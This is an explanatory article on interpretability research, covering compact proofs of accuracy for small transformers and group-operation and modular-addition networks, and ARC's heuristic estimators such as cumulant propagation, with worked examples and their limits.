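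A footnote in the paper counts against the claim. Examining the main rank-one piece of A shows that attention rises almost linearly with the size of the number, and a person would probably mention this first when explaining how the model works. But the requirements on the proofs aren't strict enough for any of them to need this fact, and Gross and colleagues conclude that an automated search for compact proofs couldn't be expected to find it.

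Later papers differ in how strongly they state the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that faithful mechanistic explanations lead to tighter bounds and more efficient proofs, which is a stronger claim than the data support. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which applies compact proofs to a newer interpretability tool, says only that explanations reduced the compute needed to obtain bounds in a toy setting. The experiments do support that claim. They also show that a strategy designed around one model works on others trained in the same way. Across the 151 seeds, the cubic bound had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

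### Limits

Gross and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits themselves. The task is a toy problem, and the models have neither MLPs nor layer normalization (a rescaling step found in most transformers). The team never managed to compact the copying table. They had also worked out the interpretation by ordinary methods before writing the proofs, so the proofs unsurprisingly brought no new insights. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs about networks and gradually became a way to grade explanations, because proofs are so hard to get.

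A loose bound may mean only that nobody has found the right inequality yet. The team sketched a method for recovering some of the sequences that the sub-cubic proof leaves out when the gap is too narrow, but didn't program it. With more work on the same explanation, the guarantee of 70.2% would probably rise. ARC later produced a heuristic estimate for the same model that roughly follows the cubic proof and comes much closer to the true accuracy, though without a guarantee.

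## Do proofs still work on other networks, and why do their bounds weaken?

The max-of-K transformers have no MLP, so the proofs about them did not involve ReLU neurons. Two studies from late 2024, both co-authored by Gross, applied compact proofs to small networks with ReLU neurons. One of them also used proofs to judge rival explanations of the same networks, which the max-of-K study had not done.

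### Rival explanations of group-operation networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained networks to combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, which together form what mathematicians call the group S5. Carrying out one permutation and then another always has the same effect as some single permutation. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and has to name the single one that combines them, written x⋆y. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. The network has one hidden layer, and its logit for an answer z is

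logit(z) = bias(z) + Σ out_i(z) · ReLU[left_i(x) + right_i(y)]

where the sum runs over the neurons, and left_i, right_i and out_i are lists of 120 numbers that belong to neuron i.

Earlier researchers had reverse engineered networks of this kind and disagreed about how they work. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) claimed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network turns x and y into such matrices, multiplies them with the help of its ReLUs, and gives the highest logit to the z whose matrix matches the product. The account doesn't explain how ReLUs, which only turn negative numbers into zero, can multiply matrices.

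Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the networks instead rely on sets of permutations called cosets. In S5, for example, the 24 permutations that send object 2 to position 4 form a coset. Each neuron's left and right numbers cancel when x⋆y belongs to a particular coset, so the neuron outputs zero. When the neuron is active, it raises the logits of answers outside that coset relative to those inside it. Many neurons with different cosets could together narrow the answers down to one.

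Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. The neurons form circuits, and each circuit uses a small set of vectors that the matrices merely shuffle. In the simplest case, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each permutation of the five objects permutes the five vectors. The circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors b and b′, which makes 25, and the neurons together add this to the logit of z:

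−Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹) b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

Here ρ(g) is the matrix of permutation g, x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x, and a is a fixed vector. The formula depends on the inputs x and y and the candidate answer z only through x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, which measures how z differs from the right answer. When z is right, this product is the permutation that moves nothing. A network that followed the formula exactly would therefore behave the same way on all 14,400 inputs, so checking one would be enough to verify them all.

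The formula also explains why networks in the 2023 study learned one four-dimensional set of matrices much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest set of vectors has five members in the common case and ten in the rare one, so the circuit needs 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

To turn the explanation into a proof, C builds an idealized network that follows the formula and runs it once to find its margin, which is how far the correct logit exceeds the largest incorrect one. For each input, C then bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is 10 and the difference can reduce it by at most 7, the real network must be right. If the difference could reduce it by 12, C counts the input as wrong. The time this takes grows with the square of the group's size, while the time for brute force grows with the cube.

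Wu and colleagues ran the proofs on 100 networks trained on S5. Brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds per network. The proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Its guarantees averaged 50.4%, with about half close to 100% and the others at 0%. A proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix-multiplication account either.

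Wu and colleagues then inspected the networks on which their own proof had failed. In many of them, the vector a varied between neurons when it should have been constant, or some pairs of vectors had no neuron, so the explanation was wrong for those networks. Among the 55% without these defects, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Ordinary checks would probably have missed the difference, because all the networks have the properties that the two earlier studies reported. One experiment in the coset study had tested the coset explanation by altering a network's activations. Wu and colleagues repeated it on a network for which that explanation can't hold, and the results were in the same direction as before.

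This is better evidence for proof length as a standard than anything in the max-of-K study, because the failed proofs led Wu and colleagues to something they didn't know about their networks. It is less conclusive against the two earlier explanations. Translating an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues wrote the coset proof while favouring a different explanation. They concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. They also show that a neuron's input numbers fit their own description if and only if they fit both earlier ones, so the earlier explanations were incomplete rather than false. A score of 0% doesn't distinguish an incomplete explanation from a false one, and they treat it as only weak evidence against an explanation.

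### An MLP that computes an integral

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that add numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Each model's attention is fixed to give both numbers equal weight, and its MLP has 512 neurons.

Earlier work had shown that these models represent numbers as angles. For a few frequencies k, each a whole number times 2π/59, the model represents a as the pair cos(ka), sin(ka), and does the same for b. Averaging the two pairs gives a point at the angle k(a+b)/2 or directly opposite it. The MLP doubles this angle to k(a+b), and the last layer gives each answer c a logit that depends on cos(k(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the right sum. But researchers had confirmed the doubling only by running the MLP on every input, and they couldn't explain how the MLP does it.

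Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, with some phase φ_i, and that the wave it adds to the logits has almost exactly twice that phase. Apart from a factor that is the same for every neuron, the neurons of one frequency together compute

Σ w_i · ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ_i)] · cos(kc + 2φ_i)

This is how someone would estimate the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron contributes a rectangle whose width is w_i and whose height is the value of the curve at φ_i. With ever more neurons, the sum approaches an integral that has a simple solution:

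∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side contains the doubled angle, so the MLP doubles angles by approximating an integral.

A proof needs a bound on the difference between the rectangles and the true area. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 part is linear, so handling it exactly takes little compute. For the |x|/2 part, the curve's slope is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance d from φ_i, the rectangle's height is off by at most 2d, so a rectangle of width 0.05 centred on φ_i misstates the area by at most 0.00125. C adds up these error bounds, plus another for neurons whose output phase isn't exactly twice the input phase. This takes one pass over the neurons and covers every input and every answer at once.

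In the model that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the bounds on relative error for the four frequencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. A bound of 1 or more would be worthless. The actual errors, computed by brute force, ranged from 0.03 to 0.05. The team also trained 150 other models. In 100 of the 151, every neuron used the same main frequency for input and output. These 100 models had 358 frequencies in total. The actual error was below 0.1 for 82% of these frequencies, and the median bound for that 82% was 0.40.

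The bound is therefore real but more than ten times too large, and it concerns the MLP's output rather than the model's accuracy. Yip and colleagues know roughly where the slack comes from. The phases are unevenly spaced, so the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and overlaps partly cancel neighboring gaps. They found no computationally efficient way to include this cancellation in the proof.

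Analyzing the MLP did correct the earlier account of these models, but the correction came from studying the neurons closely, not from shortening a proof. In the earlier account, the logits also contain the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, which is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, so the model should struggle with such pairs. But a formula without the factor fits the logits better (R² = 0.98 against 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which supports the right answer for those pairs.

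### From toy tasks to language models

Little work has applied compact proofs to more realistic models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, published in June 2026, mentions only the group and modular-addition studies as further applications of the method. It mainly studies a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories.

The paper tries to remove a bottleneck in the earlier work, where researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of model. A crosscoder is a tool that learns to describe a model's activations in many layers at once as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If there were a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, it would work for any model that has a crosscoder. The recipe in the paper replaces the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of them and follows the error from layer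 to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + new error in the layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 3 in every layer, an error of 0.01 could grow to 0.81 after four layers, even if no layer added new error.

In MLP layers, much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron. C can't go through all their combinations, so it keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature makes up only 30% of the total on average. The resulting bound is informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The researchers expected this, because a crosscoder identifies features without explaining how the model computes with them.

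Training the crosscoder with a penalty for interactions worked better. It raised the strongest feature's share from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with a 20% increase. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the crosscoder's full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. But the reconstructions got worse with depth: with all features included, they recovered more than 90% of the performance in the model's first layer and only 13% in the last. The penalty may make future proofs easier, but no one has yet used this method to prove a meaningful guarantee for a whole language model.

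### How small errors compound

When 10,000 small errors, each of size e, add up in one of a network's outputs, the total is 10,000e if they all push in the same direction. If their directions are independent, like coin flips, most cancel and the total is typically about 100e, because the spread of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. The total would go beyond 400e in either direction about once in 16,000 tries.

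A proof can't use the smaller figure unless it shows that the errors don't all add in the same direction. Otherwise, C has to allow for a total error of 10,000e, which is 100 times the typical total. With a million errors, the allowance is 1,000 times the typical total, so the overestimate grows with the size of the network. It also grows with each further step of the computation. If every step overstates the error tenfold, three steps overstate it a thousandfold.

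Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores of their max-of-K transformers. The table of scores is the product of four weight matrices. After removing the main patterns from each matrix, the team had four matrices of leftovers that looked like random noise. The proof needs to know how much this structureless noise can change the difference between two numbers' scores. For the model that the team studied by hand, different methods gave these answers:

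| Method | Largest change in the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four leftover matrices and look at the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply them down to two matrices, then use the max row-diff trick | 5.67 |
| Multiply all four, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Use the largest singular value of each matrix separately | about 43 |
| Apply the max row-diff trick without multiplying any of them | 97 |
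| Use the overall size of each matrix (its Frobenius norm) | 2,732 |

All of these are valid upper bounds, but only the first is exact. Computing a matrix's singular values takes longer than reading its entries, so 97 is the best available bound if C can read each weight only about once.

On the table's scale, each number scores about 7 points higher than the number just below it. The actual noise is about a quarter of that gap, but a bound of 97 is almost 14 times the gap, so C has to allow for noise making the head attend more to 30 than to 43. This is why the proofs that hardly multiply these matrices give such weak guarantees. In this model, the guaranteed accuracy fell from 63.5% to 29.3%.

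When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the leftover matrices with random numbers from the same distribution, the largest change averaged about 1.31. An estimate that treated the entries as random would therefore have been less than a third too low, while the bound from the proof that needs less compute is more than 50 times the true value. The true value was about four standard deviations above the random average, so the noise has some structure. The errors are bigger for larger numbers. The team suspects this is because a sequence's largest number tends to exceed the others by more when it is high, so a little noise does less harm.

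### Is proof too strict?

ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large networks, mainly because it is hard to prove a lack of structure. In most cases, nothing special happens when two parts of a network interact, but a proof has to establish this.

One of ARC's examples is the Collatz conjecture, which is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. If odd and even numbers came up at random like coin flips, the numbers would shrink in the long run. Nobody has found any structure that would keep some starting number from reaching 1, but nobody has proved that there isn't any. A local newspaper column by Evans (2026), *Collatz’s Fiendish Conjecture*, still described the problem as unsolved in late November 2026. ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics done with AI, has a proof from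 September 2026 that some fixed share of all starting numbers reach 1 quickly, and it notes that the full conjecture remains open.

ARC's other examples include the seemingly random output of cryptographic hash functions and the normality of π, which means that every string of digits appears in π as often as it would in a random sequence.

Since ARC made this argument in 2024, AI has helped to prove some famous statements of this general kind. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. One way to state the hypothesis is to assign each whole number +1 or −1 according to its prime factors and say that the running total grows hardly faster than the square root of the number of terms, much as it would with coin flips. This is the same kind of cancellation that separates 100e from 10,000e. OpenAI has also proved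 that the irrationality exponent of π, which measures how closely fractions can approximate it, is 2. Almost all real numbers share this value (Cook, 2026, *Irrationality exponent of π*), so π is typical in this respect, though the result doesn't settle how often each digit occurs.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that nothing special happens, and AI may make such proofs more common, but it is less clear that this helps with networks. Alpöge describes the first version of the Riemann proof as incredibly long, and it settles a single question that mathematicians had studied for more than 150 years. A compact proof has to be short, and it concerns the weights of one network, which the next training run will replace.

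The comparison with Collatz is also imperfect, because the conjecture covers infinitely many numbers and may have no proof. A network with a finite set of possible inputs always has a brute-force proof, so the only question is whether a much shorter one exists. Hash functions are a closer match. Anyone could in principle compute the output for every input of a given length, but nobody knows a shorter way to prove that the outputs behave randomly. If the errors in a network cancel by chance, adding them up may be the only way to prove it.

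The experiments are consistent with ARC's argument but don't establish it. They show that particular researchers didn't find tight, short proofs for a few small networks, and the group study shows that a better explanation can raise the bound from 0% to nearly 100%. But the crosscoder result is a bad sign for compact proofs, because the method no longer gave a guarantee for the whole model, even though that language model is tiny by current standards.

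### Replies from those who want guarantees

Researchers who work on compact proofs mostly accept that noise is a serious obstacle. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones like those ARC proposes. The results would then no longer be proofs in the strict sense.

Another option is to use more computation where it tightens the bound. In the max-of-K model, multiplying the leftover matrices together until only two remained reduced the bound from 97 to 5.67 and barely changed the proof's total length. In a deep network, however, nonlinear functions separate the matrices, so C can't multiply them together. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* suggests grouping similar inputs or dividing up the error differently, but predicts that tighter bounds will generally require longer proofs. Models or tools could also be trained to leave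 less noise to bound, as the paper's interaction penalty suggests.

The Guaranteed Safe AI programme offers a way around the problem. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others describe it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Gross and colleagues cite as part of their motivation. The programme calls for a world model, which is a mathematical model of how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification.

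A proof can cover what a large network produces instead of starting from the network's weights. For example, an AI system could design a controller for a power grid and supply a proof that the controller keeps the voltage within safe limits. A simple program could check the proof, and the noise inside the network that wrote it wouldn't matter. This answers ARC's objection for tasks where people can model the relevant part of the world and write down what counts as safe. It is much harder to see how it would work for a chatbot that talks to people about anything they like. Such a proof also doesn't help in judging an explanation of how the network works, because it only covers what the network produced.

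## What is a heuristic explanation, and how does it produce an estimate?

ARC's alternative to proof replaces worst-case allowances with best guesses. If nobody has found a connection between two quantities, the best guess is that there isn't one. In the 2022 paper that began this work, Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence. Someone who knows the probabilities of two events, but not how they are related, multiplies the probabilities to estimate how often both happen. For averages, the rule is E[XY] ≈ E[X]E[Y]. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating almost the same rule in 2012, but ARC wanted a version precise enough for a computer to apply.

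### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. Estimating how many there are is easy, even though proving anything about their number is extremely hard. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability 1/(ln x)². Summing this over every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

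The estimate improves when someone points out connections between whether x is prime and whether x + 2 is. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers that chance. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, to roughly 8,250, compared with the true number of 8,169.

An estimate like this can be wrong by chance. It predicts one or two pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. Overlooking a connection is a more serious source of error. For example, the same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account for chance, but not for the possibility that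 the argument omits a relevant connection.

### Heuristic estimators

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and either accepts the proof or returns nothing. Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator by analogy. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess of the quantity's value, even with no arguments. New arguments may change the guess.

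Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give the simple example of estimating the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

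The estimator doesn't search for arguments, so a person or another program has to supply them. For a neural network, the quantity being estimated might be the average output or the accuracy, and the arguments might list which neurons tend to be active together. A heuristic explanation of the network is a set of such arguments.

Running a network on a thousand random inputs and averaging the results would count as a heuristic estimator under this definition, and often a more reliable one. But this method would give the same answer if someone had scrambled the network's internal workings without changing its outputs, so it can't show why the answer is what it is. Christiano and colleagues are therefore mainly interested in deductive estimators, which produce an estimate by reasoning forward from the definition of the quantity. They admit they can't state this distinction formally. Banning randomness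 wouldn't be enough, since someone could pick the thousand inputs with a fixed formula and learn no more than before.

The 2022 paper asks for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Estimates respect proofs. Anyone who can prove that X is at least zero can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments accompany it.
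- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are still informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "related" for every case. The list also doesn't require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the valid proof has made the estimate worse.

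### From means to cumulants

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt estimates the average output of an arithmetic circuit, which is a calculation built only from additions and multiplications. The circuit's inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1).

The simplest method is mean propagation, which estimates the mean of each intermediate result in the circuit, one step at a time. It adds the two means at an addition, which introduces no error, and multiplies them at a multiplication, which is right only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. For the circuit (z1 + z2)(1 + z2), the first bracket has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so the estimate is 0 × 1 = 0. The true mean is 1, because z2 appears in both brackets and makes them correlated.

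Covariance propagation corrects this by also tracking how each pair of quantities varies together. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], so the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance. In the example, the two brackets share z2, which has variance 1, so their covariance is 1 and the estimate becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

If the circuit goes on to multiply this result by something else, the method needs the covariance between a product XY and a third quantity W. That depends on how all three vary together, which the pairwise covariances don't settle. Covariance propagation assumes that the three follow a joint bell curve, which gives

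Cov(XY, W) = E[X]·Cov(Y, W) + E[Y]·Cov(X, W)

This guess can be badly wrong. Let X and Y be independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so every covariance is zero and the method estimates that XYZ averages 0, but XYZ is always 1.

Cumulants measure what the pairwise figures miss. The cumulant of a group of quantities is the part of their average product that remains after subtracting everything due to smaller groups. For one quantity it is the mean, for two it is the covariance, and for three it is

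κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

In the coin example, every term after the first is zero, so the cumulant is 1. For quantities that have a joint normal distribution, every cumulant of three or more of them is zero.

Cumulant propagation tracks these higher cumulants through the circuit in the same way and sets any it doesn't track to zero. This generalizes the presumption of independence, since the default guess is now that no three-way or higher connection exists until someone points one out. Tracking every cumulant soon takes a lot of computation, because a circuit with 1,000 intermediate results has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. An argument can therefore be a list of the cumulants worth tracking. ARC published an improved version of cumulant propagation for neural networks in 2026.

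### Two neurons

Neural networks also contain nonlinear functions such as ReLU, so the method needs a rule for how these change means and covariances. Suppose that two neurons compute ReLU(z1) and ReLU(z2), where z1 and z2 are standard normal. Each neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If z1 and z2 follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the average product of the two outputs is

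E[ReLU(z1)·ReLU(z2)] = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / 2π

The estimate therefore depends on what someone has pointed out about z1 and z2:

| Known connection | Estimated average product |
|---|---|
| None (presumed independent) | 0.159 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.304 |
| z1 and z2 are equal | 0.5 |
| z2 is always −z1 | 0 |

We can calculate the correlation from the weights without running the network. If a and b are independent standard normal inputs, and the weights make z1 = a and z2 = 0.5a + 0.866b, then multiplying the two weights on a gives a correlation of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

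Small connections can matter a great deal when there are many of them. Suppose the next layer adds up the outputs of 100 such neurons. The average total is 39.9 whether or not the neurons are correlated, but the standard deviation of the total is about 5.8 if they are independent and about 38 if every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5. The estimated probability that the total exceeds 80 is practically zero with independent neurons but substantial with correlated ones.

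The formula for two neurons is exact, but the method loses accuracy in deeper layers. A ReLU turns half of a bell curve into zeros, so its outputs don't follow a bell curve, but covariance propagation assumes that the next layer's inputs do. Tracking third and fourth cumulants recovers some of the lost accuracy.

### Negative squares

Cumulant propagation has five of the six properties but doesn't respect proofs. It can even estimate that a square is negative on average. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, that X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and that Y and Z do too. If nobody has asked the method to track the covariance of X and Z, it assumes zero and calculates

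E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

It is easy to prove that a square is never negative. In this case, since X is close to Y and Y is close to Z, a sensible repair is to estimate the missing covariance as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. But for higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential amount of computation. They also reject replacing negative estimates with zero, because doing so discards the information behind the estimate and can break linearity.

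Another estimator has the opposite strengths. It is linear and respects proofs, but uninformative arguments can change its answers. According to Christiano and colleagues in 2024, Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis describes this estimator for Boolean circuits, which work with true and false instead of numbers. It combines every constraint that linearity and the supplied proofs impose on the estimates, then uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find estimates that satisfy them all. Each of the six properties is therefore achievable in some setting, as are some large combinations of them. Whether one estimator can have all six was still open in the 2024 paper.

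### Unpredictable errors

The linear-programming estimator shows that linearity and respect for proofs aren't enough to guarantee sensible guesses. The 2024 paper therefore proposes a further requirement, that nobody should be able to predict an estimator's errors from the arguments it has already used. Similarly, forecasters who expect to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today. The formal version of this rule in probability theory is the law of iterated expectations, under which the average of the estimates someone might hold after learning more equals their current estimate.

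Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. The closest equivalent of the law is a property called iterated estimation:

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′), where Π contains every argument in Π′

In the digits example, the estimate after the first proof is 90.5. If we give the estimator only that proof and ask it to predict its own output after the second proof, it should again answer 90.5, even though the actual output will be 90.

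Error orthogonality is a more demanding property:

G( [Y − G(Y | Π)] · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0, where Π contains every argument in Π₁ and Π₂

The term in square brackets is the error in the estimate of Y, and the other factor is an estimate of some quantity X. If high estimates of X tended to go with estimates of Y that were too low, adding a small multiple of the X estimate to the Y estimate would make the Y estimate more accurate. A good estimator should already have made that adjustment.

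Both properties are hard to use because they concern an estimator's guesses about its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule for questions of exactly that form, without improving the estimator's answers to other questions. The properties also provide little help in finding a good estimator, because they involve the code of the estimator that hasn't been found yet.

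The paper therefore tries a version that doesn't refer to itself, called accuracy. It takes a whole distribution of similar problems and asks that the errors average out over them. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0

An estimator f is accurate with respect to X if adding any multiple of X to f would not reduce the average squared error. When X is the constant 1, this means that f is right on average. Linear regression always produces an estimator that is accurate with respect to its predictors, so it looks like a natural way to combine several heuristic estimates into one.

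The regression can be infeasible to compute. If n quantities follow a joint bell curve with mean zero, the average of their product is a sum with one term for each way of dividing them into pairs. Four quantities have 3 pairings, and twenty have more than 654 million. A heuristic estimate might add up only some of the pairings. The best linear combination of two such estimates depends on how many pairings they share, and Christiano and colleagues prove that computing this number is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. Computer scientists generally believe that takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also conjecture that no efficient way of combining the estimates is exactly accurate. They found an approximate method based on random sampling, but it can take exponentially long when two estimates overlap almost completely.

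Accuracy can also conflict with common sense. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Large permanents are hard to compute, but simple estimates can be made from the row totals, the column totals or the grand total. For this table, those three estimates are 10.5, 12 and 12.5. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 10.08, close to the true value. This combination follows from a presumption of independence and is never negative for a table without negative entries, but it isn't accurate in the paper's sense. The regression that is accurate gives a negative estimate for some tables that contain only zeros and ones, even though their permanents can't be negative.

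Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is the wrong formalization, partly because the choice of distribution is arbitrary. They still think some version of the principle must hold, but had no version that satisfied them. This matters for neural networks because an explanation of a large network would consist of many arguments, and the theory doesn't yet include a general method for combining even two of them.

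### A heuristic estimate for the max-of-K model

Researchers can still make heuristic estimates in particular cases without a general theory. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, made one for the max-of-K transformer by roughly following the cubic proof but approximating the error terms that the proof has to bound. His estimate is much closer to the true accuracy of 99.92% than the proof's guarantee of 95.3% is.

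The small model that adds u(x) and w(y) shows why approximating helps. The short proof certifies only 98.4% of all pairs because it doesn't certify any of the 64 pairs with one particular y, where the model is right only if u(x) is above 6. Suppose u has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If its values follow a bell curve, about 80% of them are above 6, so a heuristic estimate counts about 51 of the 64 pairs as right, and the overall estimate is 99.7%. This could be well off if the values of u don't resemble a bell curve, and the calculation wouldn't reveal the error.

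The heuristic version isn't a better explanation just because its estimate is closer to the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues had already calculated that accuracy by brute force, and anyone who knows the answer can keep adding connections until an estimate matches it, so ARC also proposes to penalize an explanation for its complexity, measured in bits. Still, the comparison with 95.3% shows that much of the gap between the proof's bound and the true accuracy comes from worst-case reasoning, and that most of it can be closed without a completely different account of the model.

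*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis by Gabriel Wu (2025), gives heuristic estimates a more practical test by using them to train small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. A network's accuracy changes in jumps as its weights change, so ordinary training can't increase it directly and uses a substitute measure. Training on a heuristic estimate of the accuracy often worked better than training on the substitute. This test is harder than matching a known figure, because the estimate had to be useful for weights that nobody had examined.

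### Structure that nobody has named

The main worry about heuristic estimates is that they can change drastically when someone finds a connection that everyone had missed. For example, Christiano and colleagues consider the equation a³ + b³ = c³. Treating cubes as if they were scattered at random, they calculate that the equation almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 5%. But the equation has hidden structure. Any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

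Overlooking connections can also produce enormous errors. Wu estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids, in which each row, column and 3 × 3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9. Treating all 27 requirements as independent gives 0.00003 grids, which is obviously wrong. Starting from grids whose boxes are valid and treating the rows and columns as independent gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

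The missing structure here is that three boxes side by side contain each digit three times, so if the top two rows across them are valid, the third must be too. Calculating how often all three rows are valid together, doing the same for the columns, and assuming independence only between these larger groups gives an estimate of 6.66 × 10²¹, less than 1% below the true number. The example supports ARC's view that a bad estimate usually has a cause that can be found. But 15,000 doesn't look absurd, and someone who didn't know the true number would have had no warning of the error.

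ARC doesn't regard it as a flaw that its estimates can be overturned, since only a proof could rule out every possible connection. Christiano and colleagues also point to the record of this kind of reasoning in mathematics. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, though very rare ones, and in 1988 Noam Elkies showed that Euler was wrong. The smallest solution has d = 422,481. Christiano and colleagues sampled the unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia, and guess that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments.

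The reply is weaker when someone chooses the arguments to mislead. If a quantity is the sum of many positive and negative terms, an argument that correctly calculates only the positive ones can push the estimate as high as its author likes. Letting an opponent respond with negative terms doesn't always fix this, because one side may have larger terms to present. Christiano and colleagues say that anyone using arguments from an untrusted source would also have to consider how that source selected them. They hope, but haven't shown, that the worst cases involve only badly behaved quantities.

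Sampling can check a heuristic estimate of ordinary behaviour. If a network is right 99% of the time on random inputs and the heuristic estimate is 60%, the explanation leaves something out. Christiano and colleagues agree that strong enough evidence of this kind should override a heuristic argument. But one of their main reasons for wanting heuristic estimates is to predict failures too rare to show up in a sample, and sampling can't check those predictions.

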